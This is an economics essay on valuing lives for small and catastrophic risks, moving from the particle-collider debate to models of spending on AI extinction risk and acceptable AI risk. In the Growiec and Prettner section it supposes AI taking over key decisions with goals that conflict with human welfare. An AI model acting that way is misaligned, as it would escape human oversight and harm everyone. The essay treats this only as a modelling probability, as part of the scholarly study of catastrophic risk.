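Posner's own formula behaves in the same way. Stone gives it as v = r/(1 − r)^10, where v is the value of avoiding a risk r. The value per unit of risk is therefore 1/(1 − r)^10, which is 6.2 for Russian roulette, 1.01 for a 1-in-1,000 risk and 1.00001 for a one-in-a-million risk. It rises steeply at high risks, as Posner described, but barely falls at low ones.

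A threshold also makes the value of a life depend on how an analyst divides up time. The average American worker's risk of 1 in 25,000 a year is about 1 in 6 million per working day. At $5 million a life, a year of this risk is worth $200. An analyst who priced each day separately, at the discounted value of $50,000 a life, would get $2 for the same year. The collider's yearly risk of 1 in 10 million adds up to one in a million over ten years, and Posner's discount would then no longer apply.

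Posner noted that no study of the VSL covers such tiny risks. Parson answers that such a study would hardly be possible, because the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that missing data are not evidence of a lower value. People often ignore tiny probabilities, but they also exaggerate them when a danger is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, as Posner acknowledged. He cited government rules that implied values per life ranging from $100,000 (for unvented space heaters) to $92 billion (for herbicides in drinking water). Anyone who takes such behavior as a guide to the value of life would have to accept the $92 billion as well as the $50,000.

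One person can sensibly ignore a risk worth 50 cents, because thinking about it costs more than that. But a government can examine the risk once for everybody, and at $5 million a life, removing it would be worth a total of $3 billion a year to them.

The discount also conflicts with the rest of Posner's book. He blamed society's neglect of catastrophes on people's difficulty with probabilities, according to *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and Technology. Basing the value of life on how people treat tiny risks builds that neglect into the analysis. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whom Stone quotes, defends cost-benefit analysis as a way to correct predictable errors of judgment, and by that standard Posner's discount defeats the purpose of the analysis.

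### Johnson's claim that a life has one value

Johnson makes a similar complaint about irrationality but goes further, arguing that the value of a life cannot vary with the probability of losing it, because "dead is dead." Someone killed by a peach that had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying lethal bacteria is just as dead as if the odds had been one in three. Johnson therefore restores the usual $5 million per life, multiplies it by 6 billion people, and gets $30 quadrillion.

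He is right to restore it for the collider, because linear multiplication is accurate for a 1-in-10-million risk, except that lower values apply in poorer countries.

Johnson's claim fails for large risks. He attributes any disproportion between risk and compensation to irrationality, but even a rational household with $60,000 cannot pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk. Death may be equally bad at any probability, as Broome holds, but the value of money to the person changes. The peach example also doesn't support a value of $5 million, because that figure comes from workers who accepted small risks before anyone knew who would die. If only the final outcome mattered, the relevant price would be what people demand for certain death, and for most people no sum would be enough.

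Johnson also considers treating the loss from extinction as infinite. Any probability of extinction above zero, even one in a trillion, then has an infinite cost. But people who would refuse any sum for their lives still put modest prices on small risks, as Posner had noted in an earlier textbook.

At the other extreme, Johnson suggests that the loss might be zero, because American tort law awards nothing for death itself and extinction would leave nobody to grieve. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little use here. But what a court would award after a death does not determine what living people would pay to prevent it. The probability of extinction is a bigger obstacle, because it is far more uncertain than the VSL. The upper bounds that Brookhaven's panel calculated for the collider differ by a factor of 500,000, depending on the panel's assumptions.

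### Kent's limit on expected deaths

Kent judged the collider by expected deaths, without putting a money value on lives. Besides the bound that implied 120 deaths, he tested the Brookhaven panel's bounds, which it based on the survival of the Moon. For the ten-year run, these range from 1 in 50 billion, which allows about an eighth of an expected death, to 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000. In its first report, the panel had said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." It dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

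Kent considers a risk of extinction negligible only if it is well below 1 in 6 billion, the level at which one death is expected. He guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths for the sake of the collider, which is equivalent in expected deaths to a 1 in 600 million risk of extinction. A calculation in dollars would allow more deaths, because at $7 million a life, Posner's net benefit of $400 million would outweigh 57. People may set a lower limit because they object to killing anyone who never agreed to the experiment, an objection that a cost-benefit test ignores.

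Critics said Kent had left out the benefits of the research. He replied that people already consider the benefits when they decide how many deaths they would accept if those deaths were certain. Benefits can change that number. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have called off the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above 3 in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

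Kent also drew a much stricter limit from British radiation policy, which his reply does not cover. For nuclear waste sites, regulators aim to keep the risk below one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this by population, Kent concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe should be well below 10^-15 a year. He conceded that this might be too strict once the benefits of research are counted. The scaling is also doubtful, because the British limit applies to the individuals most at risk near a site and does not set the number of expected deaths regulators would accept worldwide.

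Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test," which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Over ten years, a risk of that size amounts to 60 expected deaths. Kent saw no reason why a natural risk should justify an artificial one. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that these deaths were few compared with natural ones.

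Kent's method is not limited by anyone's budget, so it can rank large risks as well as small ones. But it cannot determine how much to spend on reducing a risk, since that requires comparing deaths with dollars.

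## How much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI

To compare deaths with dollars, a government has to know what people give up to pay for safety. Charles Jones modeled that sacrifice in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, a March 2025 working paper. He writes that the question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics." His baseline answer is that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years to reduce a 1 percent risk of extinction. That figure depends on counting ten years of spending as if it were one, as the dollar amounts below show. The model is still useful for seeing how much linear pricing distorts spending decisions.

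### The choice between consumption and safety

A typical person in the model has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of a first period lasting several years, AI may kill everyone. The chance of this, p(x), falls as people spend more. Survivors have the rest of their lives ahead of them, with utility L, which a factor β discounts because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximize

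u(c) + [1 − p(x)] · β · L, where c + x = y

and stops spending when

u′(c) = −p′(x) · β · L

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones's condition depends on the effect of the next dollar, which Parson said Posner's test should have depended on too.

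It can also be written in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η · p · v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, v is about 180. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, spending comes to 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

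### The assumptions and the results

For the full solution Jones has to say how spending reduces the risk at every level. He assumes that extinction has a probability of 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and that money can remove at most half of this. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. The first period lasts ten years, so

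p = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93·s)

where s is the share of GDP spent in each of the ten years. Relative risk aversion, θ, is 2.

In Jones's calculation, the danger arrives after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40. Jones therefore cuts the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135, and discounting at 1 percent a year reduces it to 122. The cut from 180 to 135 implies that each year of life is worth a constant $250,000, which may be low. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum 2026) summarizes Viscusi's latest estimates from American wages, which are $600,000 to $800,000 a year at a 3 percent interest rate. At those values, thirty years are worth roughly $12 million to $16 million after discounting, compared with Jones's $7.5 million.

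In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. If money reduces risk more effectively, optimal spending also falls, to 12.5 percent, because people need to spend less to remove most of the removable risk. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent.

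Jones treats these inputs as uncertain, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the first period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Few runs fell in between, so the best level was nearly always either zero or a large share of GDP.

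### What linear pricing adds to the answer

With the baseline numbers, the spending condition becomes

e^(6.93·s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 4.23 is the product of the effectiveness of spending (6.93), the removable risk (0.005) and the value of life (122). The left side rises with s because each additional dollar removes less risk. The factor (1 − s)² reflects people becoming poorer as they spend more. Someone who gives up 15.8 percent of their income values a dollar about 1.4 times as much as before, which linear multiplication leaves out.

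Jones also gives a rough formula that can be worked out by hand. It treats a dollar as equally valuable however much people spend, so (1 − s)² becomes 1. It replaces the exponential with a straight line, 1 + 6.93·s, and then rounds 6.93 down to 5. The result is

s ≈ 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40

The 0.6 is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk, and the 0.2 is an adjustment for how effective the spending is. Jones says 40 percent of GDP is too large for the approximations to hold.

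Restoring the exponential while keeping the value of a dollar fixed gives

s = ln(4.23)/6.93 = 0.208

and restoring (1 − s)² as well gives 0.158. Of the 24 points between the rough answer and the full one, about 19 come from treating diminishing returns properly and 5 from the fact that people grow poorer as they pay.

This split depends on the order of the corrections. Starting from the rough formula and first letting people grow poorer gives about 20 percent of GDP, and treating diminishing returns properly then removes only another four percentage points. Either correction alone limits spending to around a fifth of GDP. The five points are still the right measure of the error from linear pricing, because they compare two calculations that differ only in the value of a dollar.

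The next table shows the same comparison for other cases in the paper. The last column gives the solution to Jones's condition with the value of a dollar held fixed.

| Case | Full solution, share of GDP | Dollar's value held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 7.6% |
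| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| $15 million a life | 20.2% | 26.7% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 11.8% |

Linear pricing is least accurate when the danger is close or when it takes a lot of money to reduce the risk. Returns to spending then diminish little over the relevant range, and people stop mainly because each remaining dollar becomes more valuable, which linear pricing ignores. When a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, people stop because little of that risk remains, so linear pricing gives nearly the same answer as a calculation that includes the rising value of money.

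The gap also depends on θ. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2025) that common estimates of how the VSL rises with income imply a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. With θ = 0.5, the full solution would be to spend about 19 percent of GDP, less than two percentage points below the linear one.

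### Ten years of spending

The baseline recommendation looks wrong when converted to dollars. A person who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8 percent of it for ten years pays about $88,000 to reduce their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about $23,000. Even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only 1.22 years of consumption, less than the 1.58 years the recommended spending costs.

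The discrepancy comes from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the first period, in which people make the sacrifice, enters the person's total utility once although it lasts ten years. Counting all ten years multiplies the cost side of the spending condition by ten, so that 4.23 becomes 0.423:

e^(6.93·s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)²

No positive s satisfies this equation, because the left side is at least 1 and the right side is at most 0.423. The best amount to spend under Jones's baseline assumptions is therefore zero. In his opening arithmetic, by contrast, he values a 1 percent risk at $100,000, based on $10 million a life, and spreads that over 20 years, which comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

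The correction doesn't change the model's mathematics, but each result now applies to a risk ten times as large. People should spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent, and nothing if it is below about 2.4 percent. In the comparison with linear pricing, the gap between 20.8 and 15.8 percent also applies to a 10 percent risk. In the simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2 percent, the best spending would be zero in about five runs out of six instead of one in three.

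Later accounts repeat the original results. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the average of 8 percent and Jones's view that even a 1 percent risk justifies large-scale economic action. A 1 percent risk can justify this, but only if spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes in his baseline.

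The size of the risk matters more in the corrected model than in the original, where a 1 percent risk was enough to justify enormous spending. Jones chose 1 percent as a cautious figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those estimates, the corrected model implies spending 8 to 16 percent of GDP.

The survey's numbers may not suit this calculation. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Some questions also covered outcomes other than death. In a similar survey two years earlier, the 5 percent median covered both human extinction and the "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The VSL prices only deaths, so it cannot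 be applied to all of that 5 percent.

Lashkari also asks whether people should treat such a vague probability like the odds in a lottery. A planner who dislikes unknown odds might act on the worst plausible estimate. Estimates run from 1 to 10 percent, and using 10 percent would by itself raise the corrected answer from zero to 15.8 percent of GDP. But the planner would also have to consider the worst plausible estimate of how much the spending reduces the risk, which could be zero.

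### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year's GDP would remove, and Jones's baseline value of one half is an assumption. But we can still use the VSL to calculate the break-even point. One percent of American GDP is $326 billion, or about $960 a person. At $10 million a life, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about 1 in 10,000. Linear multiplication is accurate for a risk this small, so the result does not depend on θ or on anyone's budget. In Jones's baseline, the first 1 percent of a year's GDP lowers the risk by only about 1 in 29,000.

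Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic about what spending can achieve. They consider a ten-year program against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They judge that the program would cost less than $400 billion and lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

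With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The program therefore lowers an American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, and across 330 million people it saves

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 expected lives

At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year lowers the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the program's benefits would exceed its cost even if only they counted.

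These are deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

Both calculations multiply a single VSL by a change in risk. This makes little difference in the cautious calculation, which values the program at $3,850 a person before discounting. By the formula with e = 1, someone who could draw only on a year's income of $60,000 would pay about $3,730, or 3 percent less. The preferred calculation values the program at about $33,000 a person, more than half of that income, while the same person would pay about $25,000, so linear multiplication overstates the benefit by roughly 30 percent. If people could draw on ten years' income, the overstatement would be about 3 percent.

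Neither correction changes the conclusion. The program costs about $1,200 a person, and even on the single-year budget, its benefits in the preferred case are about 15 times its cost.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is much less certain than the price of a life. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.004 points, less than a twentieth as much. The two figures measure different risks, since Shulman and Thornley also count pandemics, nuclear war, and catastrophes that leave billions alive. But the gap is wide enough to matter far more than whether the price of a life should fall by 3 percent or by 30.

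AI is also a small part of their program. Of a projected $320 billion, about $176 billion would go to preparing for biological threats, $122 billion to monitoring water and wastewater for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion to research on AI safety and governance. With their preferred VSL and discount rate, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about 6 in a million. Their calculation is good evidence that some spending on AI safety is worthwhile, but it does not support spending hundreds of billions on it.

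Actual spending is much lower than any of these amounts. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 article in The New York Times, cites software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent just over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. That is 0.03 percent of the $300 billion that the article takes from Jones.

A larger budget might not buy proportionally more safety. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, asked what the model assumes about risk reduction per dollar. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The commenter also worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since many people in the field already accuse each other of making the risk worse. Jones's model leaves out this possibility, because spending in it never increases the risk.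 The model also has no limit on how fast a field can grow, and an increase from $100 million to $300 billion would be 3,000-fold.

### The comparison with airbags

Wolfers brought Jones's argument to a wider audience in September 2026 with the essay "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers 2026). In Wolfers's version, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, and "nobody calls airbags a war on driving." Wolfers applies the same reasoning to AI and takes from Jones the conclusion that spending 1 percent of GDP a year, more than $300 billion, would be conservative.

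The airbag calculation is a standard use of the VSL. Airbags lower the average American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 68,000, which is worth $147, and they cost $18. The comparison also shows that protection against an unlikely event can be worth buying, even though most people who pay for an airbag will never need it.

But Wolfers knows how many lives airbags save because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year and researchers can compare cars with and without airbags. AI safety has no such record. To be as good a bargain as airbags, spending $326 billion a year would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points every year, which over ten years would remove most of a 1 percent risk. To break even, it would only have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which is easier to believe but still a guess.

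An airbag also doesn't slow the car down. A follower of Wolfers asked whether AI safety could work the same way, and Lashkari doubts that it can. He notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, whereas Jones treats safety as something people can buy without slowing AI down. If safety does slow AI, the full cost is more than $326 billion, because it includes the cost of waiting for AI's benefits.

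### What spending on asteroids reveals

The economist Judith Chevalier discussed Jones's paper at the conference where he presented it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more but questions using the VSL to decide how much. Economists have never measured the VSL for extinction, and using it here assumes that the loss of everybody equals the sum of the individual losses. She also objects to Jones's comparison with COVID-19, because people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects countries that contributed nothing.

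Chevalier looked for a danger that shares these features and for which governments have set a budget. She chose asteroids. From 2015 to 2025, by her generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on planetary defense, including DART, a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing into it. An asteroid that might end civilization hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city arrives about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States. The combined risk is

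1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 = 2.4 in a million a year

She guesses that the spending halved this risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved, at a cost of around $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

The $750,000 figure depends on which deaths and how many years Chevalier counts. She treats a strike on one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the cost to about $1.2 million a life, and it would be higher still if a civilization-ending asteroid spared some Americans. But she also describes the reduction in risk as permanent while counting only ten years of it, and counting more years would lower the cost.

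A more basic difficulty is that the average cost of saving a life does not show the most that people would pay. By Wolfers's figures, airbags also cost $1.2 million for each life they save, but drivers would pay more than that. Spending on asteroid defense implies a low value of life only if Congress could have bought more protection at a similar price and declined. Chevalier assumes constant returns to scale, which would make more protection available at a similar price. She acknowledges that the implied value of a life is higher if returns diminish, but she still thinks the spending is probably low by the standard of the VSL.

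One of Chevalier's explanations for this is that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, but the evidence she cites points the other way. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9 percent of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defense, while 60 percent said it should be a top priority. The respondents did not have to name a price, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would pay. But at $7.5 million a life, the reduction in risk she considers is worth $90 to each American, and the government spent about $9 per person. It is hard to believe that people who want asteroid defense to be a top priority would object to spending another $9.

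Countries may also be leaving the work to each other, which would explain why most of the world spends nothing on asteroids. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, which matches its lower VSL. Free-riding does not explain the American figure, however, because Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives. Those lives are worth the same to an American government whether or not the spending also protects people in Brazil. If the civilization-ending asteroids would kill everyone and the spending halved that risk worldwide, each expected life saved cost about $50,000, which is also the value Posner gave a life.

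Her remaining suggestion, that the public has trouble judging low probabilities and so puts little pressure on politicians, seems the most likely of the three. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the larger asteroids near the Earth by 2020, but at first it provided almost no money. If misjudgment explains the low spending, the $750,000 reflects neglect and is no better a guide to the value of a life than the VSL is. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, where there is no equivalent of astronomers' tables and voters cannot tell whether the government is doing enough. She notes that the 2026 federal budgets kept spending on planetary defense but cut spending on AI risk.

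### Who would pay

Free-riding matters more for AI than for asteroids, because nobody profits from making an asteroid more likely to hit. Chevalier warns that if rich countries restrain AI to make it safer, poorer countries with more need of the immediate gains may develop it faster and undo part of the benefit. Jones describes the same problem among companies in his interview with Gilson. Each laboratory reasons that the others will race regardless, so it might as well join them because it may be safer. Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips that train AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

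Larger programs can also be worthwhile if countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone. If countries split the cost in proportion to their output, the American share would be about $250 billion.

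## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

Spending on safety can lower the extinction risk from AI but may not eliminate it. If AI also makes people much richer, a government has to decide how much of the remaining risk is worth accepting. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, using a model he first set out in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

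### Growth against a yearly risk

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for each year it runs, and kills everyone with probability p in each of those years. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. With c0 for today's consumption, expected utility is proportional to

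e^(−p·T) · u(c0·e^(g·T))

One more year of AI costs each person p times the utility of being alive, u(c). It brings extra consumption of g·c, which is worth u′(c)·g·c. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

k = u(c)/[u′(c)·c] = g/p

Here k is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The number of people cancels out, as it did in the linear bill.

The VSL provides today's value of k. A VSL of $10 million implies about $250,000 for a year of life, and Jones puts American consumption at about $40,000 a person, so k is about 6. He needs this figure because relative risk aversion, θ, does not determine how much better it is to be alive than dead. With the utility of death set at zero, he writes

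u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ)

and chooses the constant ū so that k = 6 today. For θ = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year. Then g/p is 10, and AI should run until k has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, k rises by one only when consumption grows 2.7-fold, so reaching 10 takes a 55-fold increase. That requires 40 years of AI, with a 33 percent chance of extinction over that time. With θ = 2, k rises much faster with consumption, so a 57 percent increase is enough, and society stops after four and a half years with a total risk of 4 percent. With θ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years with a total risk of 2 percent.

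If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/p is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start running AI, whatever θ is. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the model. The result is just as sensitive to the value of life. His later paper on safety spending puts consumption at $56,000, which lowers k to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility, society would then run AI for about 5 years at the 2 percent risk. At the 1 percent risk, it would run AI for 55 years and accept a 42 percent chance of extinction over that time.

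The simple model also assumes that the economy stops growing when AI stops. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds 2 percent growth in the years without AI. Among the cases where the planner still runs AI, the largest change is from running it for 37 years to running it for 15.

### The limit when riches are unlimited

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between adopting AI, at a one-time extinction risk p, and doing without it forever. In the case most favorable to AI, survivors immediately get unlimited consumption.

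With θ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is ū − 1/c. For k to equal 6 today, ū must be 7, so an American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. Infinite consumption would add only the last seventh. If consumption stayed at its present level without AI, the largest risk worth taking would therefore be 1/7, or 14 percent. For any θ above 1, the same steps give

p_max = 1/[1 + (θ − 1) · k]

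This is the same kind of ceiling that leads some people to refuse any payment for a large added risk.

The limit is lower once the alternative includes ordinary growth, because people would get part of that last seventh anyway. Jones assumes 2 percent growth without AI and discounts future utility at 2 percent a year, including 1 point for ordinary mortality. A utility of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people miss 1/c of that utility each year, and the missing part shrinks by 2 percent a year, so its total value is 1/0.04, or 25. The risk is just worth taking when

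(1 − p) · 350 = 350 − 25

which gives p = 7.1 percent. If AI brings 10 percent growth instead of unlimited riches, the limit is 4.9 percent, so going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth justifies only about two more percentage points of risk. With θ = 3 the limits are 2.6 and 1.9 percent.

A higher value of life lowers the limit further. Dividing Viscusi's latest estimates of $600,000 to $800,000 for a year of life by consumption of $56,000 would bring it down from 7.1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

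If utility is logarithmic or θ is below 1, utility has no ceiling, and unlimited riches would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a θ above 1. But the choice of utility curve should depend on evidence, including evidence on the VSL, rather than on how comfortable the conclusion is. In this model, the value of a year of life rises by θ + 1/k percent when consumption rises by 1 percent, so a θ of 2 implies an elasticity of about 2.2.

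Studies that follow one population over time fit this best. Costa and Kahn's elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0 for American workers limits the extinction risk that unlimited riches could justify to 25 percent at 1.5 and 9 percent at 2.0. The elasticity of 3.0 from Chengdu lowers the limit to 3 percent. The wage studies that put the American elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 imply a θ well below 1, and so no limit. The data therefore support a limit only if the studies over time are the better guide.

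### When AI also lengthens life

Extra money adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Jones considers an AI that cuts mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting.

| θ | 10% growth | Unlimited riches | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited riches and half the mortality |
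|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Most of the increase in the lower two rows comes from lower mortality rather than higher consumption. Halving mortality lowers the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the discounted number of years from 50 to 66.7. A 25 percent risk of losing 66.7 years leaves an expected 50, so people break even at that risk even if their consumption doesn't rise. This calculation doesn't use the VSL, because both the gain and the loss are measured in years of life.

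Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a whole analysis on this comparison. He counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI cured aging and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching AI then raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

or whenever p is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

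The 97 percent figure assumes that a year in the thirteenth century of a life is worth as much as a year in the next few decades. A 3 percent discount rate reduces the 1,400 years to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, which lowers the break-even risk to 44 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom therefore also models additional years as having diminishing value, and he warns that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

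Even when launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it, launching it later may be better still. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model with 3 percent discounting is 2.6 years. A treatment for aging that did not depend on superintelligence would justify a longer delay, since people could wait for safer AI without dying of aging in the meantime. Longer life therefore offsets extinction risk only to the extent that people cannot get it more safely.

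Jones's result also depends on whose utility he counts. His planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, so lower mortality is good partly because it makes the population larger. When the planner discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk with longer lives rises above 90 percent, even for θ = 3. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent for θ = 2. Almost all of that difference comes from people who do not yet exist, whom the VSL does not cover.

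### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones assumes that extinction happens at once or not at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow it to come later. They start with transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives with probability p1, takes over the main decisions with probability p2, and then has goals that conflict with human welfare with probability p3. If its goals are good at first, it may still be unable to correct them as circumstances change, with probability p4. The chance of doom is

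p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Setting all four at one half gives 19 percent.

In this framework, the economy can grow 20 to 30 percent a year only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. The planner chooses between that growth, with its dangers, and growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover. In the preferred case, with θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses AI altogether.

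The 0.28 percent is far below Jones's limits, even though Growiec and Prettner assume a lower θ and faster growth, because they do not match their utility function to the VSL. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that this minimum is about 1/47,000 of today's level, or around a dollar a year for an American. With the zero point that low, nearly everyone is already close to maximum utility and has little to gain from growth. The next table shows the value of a year of life that this implies, and how the acceptable risk changes when that value is set to Jones's six years of consumption instead.

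| θ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At θ = 1.5, the original figures imply a VSL of nearly $700 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, far above any estimate from wage studies. Matching the model to a VSL of about $10 million makes the acceptable risk more than 50 times as large, so the warning that AI must be almost completely safe depends on the choice of minimum consumption.

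Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption a planner would give up, every year forever, to have the growth without the danger. With θ = 1, where their value of life is closer to the usual estimates, the planner would give up 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that world grows by 30 percent a year, so even after this sacrifice it would return to today's level in about seven years.

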